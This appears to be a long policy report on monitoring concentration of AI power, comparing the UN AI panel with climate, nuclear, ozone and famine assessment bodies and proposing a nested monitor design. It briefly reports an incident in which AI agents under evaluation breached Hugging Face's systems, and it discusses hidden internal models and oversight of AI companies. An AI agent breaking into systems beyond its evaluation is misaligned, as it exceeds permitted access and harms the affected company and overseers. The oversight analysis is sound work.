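According to one study that the UN panel cites, the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow three- to eightfold from one annual report to the next. The panel can publish short thematic briefs in between.

The panel published the first on 21 September 2026. It covered an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the panel took a few months at most to publish. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel released an "advance unedited version" as world leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly. Its findings did not need the UN's review or approval.

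The panel had to give up some scrutiny in return. Tony Oweke had pointed out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, June 2026) that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. This seems a fair exchange for a recent incident, because a careful assessment a year later might describe agents that nobody used any more. But an unedited brief is easier to attack, and one serious error in it could also hurt the reputation of the annual reports.

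The evidence was harder to obtain than the permission to publish. The panel synthesises existing research and has no inspectors to send into a company. OpenAI was running the agents and Hugging Face owned the systems they entered, so the two companies would have held most of the first-hand records. Because they had different interests, either might have objected if the other's public account had contradicted its own records. If something similar had happened entirely inside one company, the panel might never have heard of it.

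An attempt to gain power through AI would probably be of this second kind. If a chief executive secretly instructed an AI system to favour his own interests, no outside victim would have a separate set of records, and those who knew would have strong reasons to keep quiet. A fast panel is useful only after somebody has discovered such an attempt.

### The plan for several reports

Before the UN panel existed, Pouget and Dennis (2024) proposed dividing the work between several reports in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. As *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* summarises the proposal, the UN would bring governments together for a fairly slow assessment of broad policy questions, involving both scientists and government experts. Another organisation would rely on academics to assess extreme risks from powerful AI. It would publish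 more often and feed its results into the UN's work. Similar efforts could take on other pressing subjects.

According to Scholefield and colleagues, Pouget and Dennis wanted the UN to cover benefits as well as risks, so that as many countries as possible would take an interest. They also wanted to involve policymakers, as the IPCC does. They thought governments could not have made the progress they had on climate change and biodiversity without a shared scientific understanding.

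Much of this now exists. The UN panel covers benefits and risks, while the International AI Safety Report concentrates on the most advanced systems, and the panel draws on the report. The UN panel turned out to be about as fast as the report, which was supposed to be the quicker of the two. The role of governments has changed, because they have no more control over the panel's text than over the report's. As a result, there are two assessments by independent experts and no government-approved one.

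It may have been a lucky accident that governments don't have to approve the panel's report sentence by sentence. If they did, the United States and China could between them block most of the important statements about AI concentration. But the panel also lacks the commitment from governments that approval is meant to secure. It presents its annual report to them at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where they can discuss it without accepting any of it.

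The idea of further reports on other subjects has made less progress. The UN panel gives AI power concentration a few pages, and the International AI Safety Report has no chapter on it. Neither has a team whose main job is to track it from year to year.

### Objections to the UN panel

Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI and remains worried about who might influence the panel. Four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, some of which have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees. This count excludes any members with ties to companies elsewhere.

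The United Nations answers such doubts in general terms, saying that members serve independently of any government, company or institution. As UN experts, they must promise not to take instructions on their work from a government or any other source, but this does not remove an employee's interest in keeping their job. Still, four of the 40 members could not easily stop a finding, because the panel publishes by broad agreement and nobody has to endorse every point. The panel has also published a brief about a serious failure at OpenAI. Excluding everyone from industry would remove some of the few people who know how the leading systems work. It would be more useful to publish members' financial interests and keep them away from passages about their employers.

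The panel may lack clear rules for doing so. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution, which did not set out how the panel would get its rules of procedure. The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity each have an assembly of member governments that decides such rules, including how to handle conflicts of interest. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some way to guide the panel's administration and a greater part in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

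The IPCC's recent history gives some support to the richer countries' position, because its assembly of governments blocked the timetable. But vague rules do not protect a panel from influence, since someone still has to decide what happens when members disagree. Without a written procedure, that may be the co-chairs or the officials who organise the meetings. Governments had not wanted to entrust the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, but that office now coordinates it, with staff from other UN agencies. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on the content.

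The UN has sometimes claimed too much for the panel. Amandeep Singh Gill, who heads that office, said the inequalities it described were "now on the record, independently verified, and impossible to set aside". But the panel had summarised other people's research without verifying all of it, as the figures on computing power and notable models show. Governments can also still set its findings aside.

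McNeil (2026) makes a different objection in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*. The panel warns that a few companies control AI, but it also promotes spreading AI to poorer countries, which requires private investment. A government might build a data centre through a local firm and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models. McNeil thinks a proposed global fund for AI could deepen this dependence if the dominant companies supplied its money, computing power or expertise.

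The panel can answer that its mandate does not allow it to prescribe policy, so it could not have recommended breaking up companies or redistributing control over computing power. It also says that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may lose practical control over them. McNeil credits it with confronting the economics of AI more directly than earlier UN documents did. But the mandate is an incomplete defence, because the panel does write that the global fund "may help". The Secretary-General had already proposed that fund, which makes it easier to describe as neutral.

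McNeil's objection also affects how a monitor should measure concentration. Pilz and colleagues assign machines to the country where they are located. If an American company built a large data centre in Kenya, the American share of the world's computing power would fall on this measure and AI would appear less concentrated, even though the company had gained computing power and Kenya had become more dependent on the company.

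## What the six cases have in common and where they differ

The bodies that assess AI can publish freely but depend on what companies disclose. Climate scientists have plenty of evidence, but governments can stall the body that assesses that evidence. The table compares all six fields on the four questions from the opening section.

| Field | Who collects the raw evidence? | Who may publish alone? | Who can block the central finding? | Who pays? |
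|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Universities, weather services, space agencies | All of them | A few determined governments, because the IPCC works by consensus | Member governments, through a trust fund; national science budgets |
| Nuclear safeguards | IAEA inspectors, usually with the inspected state's permission; intelligence services | Intelligence services, if their governments agree | The 35-member Board, if a majority does not support the finding | Member governments; the United States pays about a quarter |
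| Nuclear tests | A shared network of stations on members' territory; national seismometers | National data centres and institutes such as NORSAR | Nobody, because the CTBTO gives no verdict | Member governments |
| Ozone | NOAA, AGAGE and a few regional stations | All of them | No single government, since governments do not approve the science panel's text | Largely US agencies, with help from several other countries |
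| Famine | UN agencies, charities, clinics, FEWS NET | FEWS NET, as long as its funder allows it | A government can obstruct the Famine Review Committee but cannot veto it | The United States for FEWS NET; other funders for the IPC |
| AI | Mostly the companies; evaluators and researchers collect what they can | Evaluators, research groups, universities | No government; the UN panel's members need broad agreement | Four voluntary donors for the UN panel; British and Canadian institutes for the International AI Safety Report |

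Who collects the evidence probably matters most. A government that dislikes a finding about CFC-11 or the climate can do little more than delay the official account, because it can't stop others from sampling the air or reading published research. Iran, Israel and AI companies have more control because they can restrict access to the bombed sites, Gaza and company records respectively, leaving everyone with too little evidence to reach a firm conclusion.

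Adding independent monitors helps much less in those fields. A second nuclear inspectorate would be kept out of the same tunnel as the first, and another team of famine analysts would have to work from the same telephone surveys. A satellite photograph or a defector helps more, because the information comes from a different source. Nuclear testing is a mixed case because seismic waves cross borders, but the government that set off a small explosion may have the best recording of it.

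Governments seldom disputed a finding with better evidence. Israel came closest, since its argument about the cut-off for arm measurements had some merit. More often a government delayed a report, kept people out, withdrew money or questioned the monitor's motives. No single government can close the IPCC, but a handful can stall it. FEWS NET did not need a national group's agreement to issue an alert, but one funder could shut it down. The best argument the cases offer for having both a central body and independent monitors is that a method that works against one often fails against the other.

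No field has fully avoided a trade-off over the role of governments. Delegates who approve a text find it harder to disown later, but they can also stall it by withholding approval. The IAEA's Board avoids deadlock by voting. Governments have not edited the UN panel on AI's work, but they have promised nothing in return. The ozone panels perhaps manage the trade-off best, since governments request a report and then leave the science panel to write it. However, the ozone panels have not had to accuse a government determined to resist.

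The six cases rely on fewer funders than the table suggests. American agencies pay for much of the measurement behind both the climate and the ozone assessments, and the United States is a large contributor to most of the other bodies. On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026) ordering withdrawal from 66 bodies, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*). The six cases are therefore not separate tests of the design, since one government's change of policy affected several of them within about a year.

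### How much protection several monitors give

A simple calculation with invented figures shows why the right to publish independently matters so much, and why a shared funder can undo its benefit.

Suppose five independent monitors report to one central body. Whenever a real danger appears, someone tries to silence each monitor and the central body, and each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success. The central body collects no evidence itself, so it can issue a warning only if at least one monitor reaches it.

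If the monitors may speak only through the central body, they add no protection, because the public hears nothing whenever that body is silenced, about 30% of the time. If they may publish alone, the public hears nothing only when all five fail, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Official confirmation still fails about 30% of the time, so governments would often hear a warning they had no obligation to take seriously.

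If a common cause, such as a shared funder pulling out, also has a 10% chance of silencing all five monitors together, the chance of total silence rises to 10.2%, which is the 10% from the common cause plus 0.24% of the remaining 90%. Adding five more monitors with the same funder would reduce it only to 10.0%. Finding a different funder for just one of the original five would reduce it to 3.2%, because that monitor would still have a 70% chance of speaking if the others lost their funding.

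Letting every monitor publish also lets mistakes through. If each of the five monitors raises a false alarm in 5% of the periods without danger, at least one will do so in 22.6% of those periods. A central body can reduce the confusion by waiting until several monitors agree. The next table shows the benefits and drawbacks of waiting, assuming that a real danger arises in one period out of fifty, that every monitor notices it, and that nobody silences false alarms.

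| Monitors that must agree | False alarm in a safe period | True warning defeated by silencing monitors | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.24% | 8% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.1% | 47% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 16.3% | 94% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 47.2% | 99.7% |
| 5 | under 0.0001% | 83.2% | almost 100% |

If a single monitor can trigger a warning, only about one warning in twelve is real, because real dangers are so rare in this example. Requiring three of the five monitors to agree makes a warning worth acting on, but the warning then fails if three are silenced, which happens 16.3% of the time. The official warning also fails if the central body is silenced, which brings its total failure rate to about 41%. Requiring all five to agree gives every monitor a veto, much as consensus does for governments at the IPCC.

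Landau's 1969 defence of duplication did not deal with this trade-off. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, built on Landau's work to explain the loss of the space shuttle and extended the theory to cover both kinds of error. Requiring a second approval before a launch makes a faulty shuttle less likely to take off, but it also makes a sound one more likely to stay on the ground.

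A central body can weigh reasons, as the Famine Review Committee does, instead of counting how many monitors agree. It can then endorse a single monitor with a strong case, which a rule requiring three would prevent. But this also gives the body more discretion, which gives others more reason to try to capture it.

### When monitors make the same mistakes

Monitors may also share a method, a data source or a way of thinking, and so tend to be wrong together without any single event that disables them all. Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if two monitors' errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For *n* monitors with the same correlation between every pair, a formula that the survey statistician Leslie Kish popularised gives the effective number of independent ones:

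n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five monitors with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.67 independent monitors (5 divided by 3). Adding more helps very little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which here is 2.

Researchers have measured this correlation among AI models, but they can seldom measure it among human organisations because doing so requires many judgements with known answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how two sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other or contradicted it. An answer counted as correct if most of a hundred people had chosen it. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and five of them would have been equivalent to 1.96.

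The majority vote of the nine models was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same individual quality would have reached about 94%. The best single model did as well as the whole panel. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven, whereas unanimous independent judges would almost never have been. Kohli tried cleverer ways of combining the votes, but they recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. A central body may therefore struggle to correct for shared errors by weighing its sources more carefully.

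Choosing more varied judges helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges to check product descriptions for online shops, and found an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between those from different families. Together, the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. AI models may well resemble one another more than a university resembles an intelligence service, so these figures should not be applied to human monitors. But when there are many monitors, even a low correlation matters. Pennell and Reichler used other methods to estimate that 24 climate models were equivalent to about eight independent ones, and by Kish's formula an average correlation of only 0.09 would have the same effect.

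The formula assumes that every pair of monitors is about equally correlated, which won't be true if a few of them are closely related. (Kohli checked the result with a method that does not need this assumption and got 2.16.) It also describes how much averaging reduces error, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that even this reading is exact only when the judges' errors vary equally. The formula does not give the chance that all the monitors fall silent. If a single event decides half the time whether all five monitors speak, and each speaks or stays silent independently the rest of the time, the correlation is 0.5 and the chance of total silence is 15.1%. Another arrangement with the same correlation could give a different chance.

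### Where the cases depart from the arithmetic

The invented figures give every monitor the same chance of being silenced. In practice, someone who wants to suppress a finding will target the weakest monitor or the one whose silence matters most. USAID could get FEWS NET's alert withdrawn, but not the Famine Review Committee's. If only one monitor has access to the evidence, the other four may be free to speak but have no evidence to report.

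The calculation also counts only complete silence, although a delay like the IPCC's or a gap in coverage like FEWS NET's on Gaza is often enough to stop a warning from working. Monitors that nobody has silenced may still miss the danger, or take years to be sure of it, as they did with CFC-11.

Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that adding a monitor leaves the others as safe as before. Scott Sagan's work on nuclear security gives reasons to think it can make them less safe.

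### Sagan's warning about extra safeguards

After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan gave three reasons why adding guards could make the sites less secure.

An added part can cause a failure that brings down the whole system. A four-engine airliner is less likely to lose all its power than a two-engine one, but it has more engines that might catch fire. Similarly, each new guard might be working for the attackers. Guards may also try less hard because they expect their colleagues to deal with any trouble, which Sagan called social shirking. People who feel better protected may take more risks, which he called overcompensation.

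Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested these ideas in a computer simulation and found support for the first two. Managers in the model hired guards whenever security fell short of a target. Security improved at first, but the number of infiltrators grew as recruitment outran supervision, and security began to fall before it reached the target. The managers then hired more guards. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration worse. In the model, overcompensation alone did not reduce security, but it left the site more exposed to an infiltrator.

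In something like infiltration, the United States hid listening equipment among the UN inspectors' equipment in Iraq, and the exposure helped to end the inspectorate. The two kinds of monitor still interfere with each other. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) describes a letter in which Iran complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and insisted that nobody should misuse what inspectors learned. Iran's main stated reason for refusing talks was the threat of further attack, and it may have welcomed another excuse. Still, the American attempt to learn more gave Iran one more argument for keeping inspectors out.

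Shirking is harder to see from outside. Several AI assessments repeat Epoch AI's figures, and each team may assume that another has checked them. Michael Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) criticised earlier research for treating the behaviour of duplicate agencies as fixed. In Ting's model, each agency chooses how hard to work and may have different goals from its political master, so adding a second agency can change what the first one does. The closest example of overcompensation is outside the six cases, in the pre-2008 banking rules that made highly rated securities cheaper for banks to hold.

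*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004) points out that Sagan's warning does not prove that adding guards is a mistake. In one of Sagan's examples, a single guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are useless. Bunn instead assumed that each extra guard lowers the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. If the guards' efforts otherwise combine independently, their combined effectiveness peaks at about 84% with two guards on Sagan's assumption and at about 92% with five on Bunn's. With a reduction of only 5%, combined effectiveness soon approaches 100% as guards are added. No public data showed which assumption was right.

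Bunn also noted that a larger guard force can contain a traitor more easily. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a disaster, but one among twenty probably is not. With more staff, a site can also require two people to be present for any critical task. The same seems to apply to monitors. If several laboratories tested the same sample and a government captured one of them, it would have to explain why that laboratory's result differed from the rest.

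Whether another monitor helps therefore depends on what it shares with the existing ones. A new organisation that takes its own measurements and has no access to others' secrets can do little damage beyond raising false alarms, but one that works inside the central body, under its name, can discredit everyone. Bunn recommended using mock attacks to test whether extra guards help, and the CTBTO's practice inspection in Namibia is a similar test for monitors.

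### The central body as a target

Critics of centralisation can fairly object that a nested design creates a target that a loose collection of monitors would not have. The IPCC's troubles support this objection. Even the budget that governments agreed in December 2026 may have kept the panel under their tight control. A member of Carbon Brief's staff had heard that it allowed work to continue only until the next meeting, in March, and put off other important decisions.

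But scientists kept publishing when governments stalled the panel, so those governments did not gain control of the evidence. Removing the central body would shift the pressure to the separate monitors, some of which have a single funder and no powerful allies.

Dividing the work also has theoretical support. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, modelled regulators who would take a bribe if they gained from it. They showed that splitting tasks and means of monitoring among several regulators can limit the damage, because each has less discretion to abuse. They assumed that the regulators compete, which monitors paid by the same funder may not do.

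The complaint is strongest against a central body that also has sole access to the evidence, as the World Bank's *Doing Business* team did. The inspectors in Iraq had access that nobody else could replace, which made it tempting to exploit and damaging to lose. There is less to gain from capturing a body that only assesses evidence others have collected. Governments still have reason to stall such a body, because they can dismiss a scientific paper more easily than an official report.

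### Letting the accused choose a source

If monitors publish conflicting findings, the accused can quote the most convenient one. A think tank critical of the IPC did this in June 2024, when the Famine Review Committee disagreed with FEWS NET about northern Gaza. Similarly, in the dispute over China's alleged nuclear test, China could point to the CTBTO's first statement, while American officials had their own reading of the signal.

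In that dispute the monitors disagreed mainly because the evidence was weak, and a single official assessor would have had no better recording. Their disagreement also meant that neither Washington nor Beijing could claim that independent seismologists had settled the matter in its favour.

Suppressing a disagreement can do more harm than airing it. FEWS NET's open dispute with the committee left readers better informed than the withdrawal of its alert in December 2024. Disagreement is also one of the main ways to find mistakes. Landau, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), warned that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors.

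Not every disagreement is useful. A minister who sees two very different numbers, with no explanation, has a good excuse to wait. Forster and colleagues avoided creating that excuse by explaining most of the gap between their emissions estimate and the total that governments had reported. A central body can do the same for the monitors it draws on by saying which differences come from definitions, which come from missing data and which remain unexplained. Anyone who quotes the most convenient figure then also has to defend the reasons behind it.

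## How a nested monitor of AI power could work

A central body can explain a disagreement between monitors only if they measured the same thing in different ways. For AI power, someone first has to choose what to measure and then obtain evidence that is mostly inside companies.

Parts of this design already exist. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for a law that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a common measure of how fast AI models are improving. The evaluator METR has negotiated the right to reveal when a company censors METR's reports. The choice of indicators, the rules, the deadlines and the alarm are new to this report, although most of the rules are based on something that worked, or would have helped, in one of the six fields.

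### Five things to measure

| Indicator | Who holds the data | One route | A different route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI computing power held by the largest owners | Chipmakers, cloud companies, data centre operators | Chip sales, company accounts and announcements | Satellite photographs of data centres and records of their electricity supply |
| Gap between a company's internal and released models | AI companies | Evaluators inside the company test its best unreleased model | Researchers look for results that no released model could have produced |
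| How much AI is speeding up a company's AI research | AI companies | Evaluators study internal data and interview staff | Researchers track public test scores |
| A government's dependence on one AI supplier | Ministries and their suppliers | A national audit office reads the contracts | Journalists and researchers collect tender notices and company accounts |
| How many people must agree before anyone can redirect a leading AI system | AI companies, ministries, armed forces | A security auditor inspects permissions and logs | Current and former staff talk to a protected channel |

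The first three indicators concern whether somebody is acquiring power, while the last two come closer to showing whether anyone else could still refuse or reverse it. None of them directly measures whether a majority of people have lost power, so the central body would still have to judge whether this has happened.

Researchers already estimate computing power from announcements and sales, but they miss whatever nobody announces. A large data centre still needs a building and a lot of electricity, so a second team working from photographs and grid records would make different mistakes. That team could not see which chips were inside or who was using them. The monitors should report who uses computing power as well as who owns it, because a company that rents most of its computing power would otherwise look small.

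The gap between internal and released models matters because a company could use the stronger model itself or give it to a single ally. Evaluators can express the gap as time. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) used a METR chart on which Anthropic's test scores were rising by about 29 points a year. Two unreleased models differed from public models of the same date by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress. Outsiders have less information. In August 2026, two METR researchers examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether AI had sped them up, according to METR's *Notes*. A similar record could show when an unreleased model had done something public models could not, but only if the company chose to announce it.

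The third indicator already has a worked example. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. It used Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the 1.4 estimate: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

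The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), took the public route and found that the scores of Anthropic's released models alone had similarly begun to rise about twice as fast. OpenAI's scores had done the same in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links that earlier change to models trained to reason at length, which came before AI agents could do much research. nostalgebraist therefore suspects that Anthropic got the same boost later. METR, however, tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The two routes thus agree about the speed but not the cause, which matters more because a one-off boost ends, while AI that improves AI might keep widening a company's lead. Both routes also rely on versions of Epoch AI's index, so their agreement about the speed is weaker evidence than it seems.

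Stead and Hobbs warn that whoever controls AI infrastructure on which a government depends could dictate terms to it. They call the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War "a warning shot" for such risks. A ministry's spending on a supplier is a poor measure of this dependence, because even a cheap contract can cover the software that runs the tax system. The audit office could instead ask each ministry which services would stop within a week if its supplier withdrew, and test some of the answers by switching a service off for a day. Auditors with security clearance might also be able to read secret contracts that journalists would never see.

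The fifth indicator would be the most revealing and is probably the hardest to get. Logs may show that two people approved every change to a model's instructions, but the monitors would need to hear from staff to learn whether the second person would have dared to refuse.

### The rules

1. Any monitor may publish whenever it likes. It sends the central body a copy on the day of publication, not before.
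2. The two monitors of an indicator have different main funders, and neither takes money from anyone it is measuring. Funders pay the central body several years in advance.
3. Monitors publish their raw data where they can. Where they cannot, at least two of them keep copies, so that nobody can alter a record unnoticed.
4. When a monitor raises an alarm, the central body has 30 days to publish an answer. It may accept the alarm, reject it or find the evidence too weak to tell, but it must give reasons. If the evidence is too weak, it must name what is missing and who holds it.
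5. Members of the central body who disagree can print their dissent beside the finding.
6. A majority of the central body's experts approves each finding. Governments may comment. They may also ask to remove a dangerous detail, on which a reviewer from another country rules within five days, but they cannot delay the conclusion. If the experts have not voted by the deadline, the staff publish the draft and mark it as unapproved.

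Under the sixth rule, doing nothing leads to publication, which responds to the IPCC's troubles, where doing nothing favours whoever wants delay. The fourth rule responds to the possibility, described by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, that clear evidence about AI may arrive only after the chance to act has passed. A deadline forces the central body to state how much it knows before it is certain.

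These rules have drawbacks. A company or a government could pay a friendly organisation to raise false alarms until the central body's staff had no time for anything but answering them. The central body would need to be able to answer a repeated alarm by referring to its earlier answer, and it should keep a public record of how often each monitor's alarms prove justified. The funding rule may be the hardest to keep, because people who made their money in technology are likely donors to this kind of work, and two separate foundations may depend on shares in the same few companies.

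### An invented alarm

Suppose an AI company called Orrin has built two large data centres but has not released a better model for eight months. A university group that tracks computing power from photographs and electricity records publishes a warning that Orrin may be using a much stronger model than it sells.

The central body's 30 days begin. There are several possible innocent explanations, such as a failed training run or Orrin renting its chips to other companies. Six days later, a second group reports that Orrin's released models score much lower than expected for its computing power. The central body counts the two reports as one because the second group took its figure for computing power from the first.

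On day 12, evaluators working inside Orrin test the company's best unreleased model. Their funder supports neither group. The model scores 18 points above the best released model. The best public score has been rising by 24 points a year, so Orrin's model is about nine months ahead. The test could be off by four points either way, so the lead could be between seven and eleven months.

Orrin confirms that the model exists and says it is holding it back for safety testing. This may well be true, and a monitor that treated every unreleased model as evidence of a plot would punish companies for being careful. The evaluators mainly need to know who is already using the model, so they ask for the usage logs. Orrin shows them the logs for its own researchers but withholds those for one outside customer.

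On day 19 the audit office in Orrin's home country discloses that the interior ministry has a contract with the company. The government objects that the contract is a matter of national security and asks the central body to wait. The government gets the location of a data centre removed from the draft but gets no extra time.

On day 30 the central body reports that Orrin has a model seven to eleven months ahead of the public ones and that someone outside the company is using it. It has not established whether this customer is the ministry or what the customer does with the model, and it says that Orrin holds the missing logs. Two of the body's twelve experts dissent because they think the finding will encourage companies to release models before they are safe.

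The finding gives the country's parliament a specific question to put to a specific minister, though it does not prove that anybody is seizing power. If Orrin had expelled the evaluators on day 10, the central body could only have published an outside estimate and reported the expulsion, and most governments would probably have waited for more evidence.

### What outsiders can do with one company's figures

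In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a kind of data that AI companies rarely share. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the later training that turns it into an assistant, so a lower loss is better. He acknowledged that the figures would help competitors but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

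Two days later METR published an independent analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The figures covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra and colleagues fitted a line with a single bend, in February 2026. The measure fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and by about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast.

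Outsiders could repeat this calculation but not the measurements, because OpenAI supplied the test text, ran the tests and decided what to publish. METR could interpret the results independently, but it had to rely on OpenAI's data.

The interpretation soon drew objections that more data might have settled. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Catching up in this way would produce the same bend without any help from AI, and gw thought METR was wrong to leave this explanation out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried the curve's shape might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI had admitted the test text was small.

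Loss also misses what a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from success and failure at tasks. The bend in OpenAI's loss also does not appear in broader capability indexes. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use longer answers. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis that METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

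One company's disclosure prompted another's. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in reply, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), although he listed drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Competition may have encouraged this disclosure, even though it led credit rating agencies to loosen their standards. Each company can still stop publishing when the figures become awkward.

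Two companies' curves are also hard to compare if each company uses its own test text and its own way of splitting text into pieces. A monitor could write a new test text, keep it secret and watch each company run it. The figures would then be far more useful for tracking power, because the monitor could tell whether loss had fallen across the whole industry or at only one company.

### What evaluators see inside

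METR's work at Anthropic shows what deeper access allows. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing.

In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers advance faster. METR was free to disclose this removal and to list important evidence it could not discuss.

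Anthropic's reason for the deletions is respectable, but readers can't tell whether it applies to all of them. Readers of the famine committee's report on Gaza had a similar problem, because it relied on surveys from unnamed organisations. A longer public report might not help much if the most useful details really are dangerous. It would be better to let a second team, with a different funder, read the same evidence and publish its own conclusion.

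The access did reveal one important difference that nobody could have noticed without seeing both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

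METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish that disagreement, which the World Bank's managers would probably not have let the *Doing Business* team do. But the arrangement was voluntary, which gives an evaluator that wants to be invited back a reason to be tactful.

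### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what employees feel able to tell them. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". The company said on 9 October that an investigation found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and gave few details.

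The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers that summer. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

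Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Some confidentiality rules are clearly legitimate, since an employee who passed on a customer's data or a method for building stronger models could do real harm. METR had published its report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, so the dismissals did not prevent that finding from being published.

The effect on the next investigation may be worse. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, its employees have learned that contact with an approved evaluator can end in dismissal, without learning exactly what their colleagues did wrong. Cautious employees would therefore say less. The researchers wrote that they feared the dismissals would discourage open disagreement about safety in this way.

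Before work begins, a company could reduce the problem by agreeing with the evaluator on a written list of what employees may discuss freely, what must go through a secure channel and what they may not share. If the company later accused an employee of breaking the rules, an arbitrator acceptable to both sides could examine the evidence in private before any dismissal, so the company would not be the only judge of whether the employee had told the evaluator too much. Employers would dislike this, and it would not protect someone who leaked carelessly.

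### Making access a duty

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. Anthropic has committed to doing so and has begun, and Amodei adds that a White House accord has advocated similar steps across the industry. In November he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over the work of improving AI, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The government could also block risky training.

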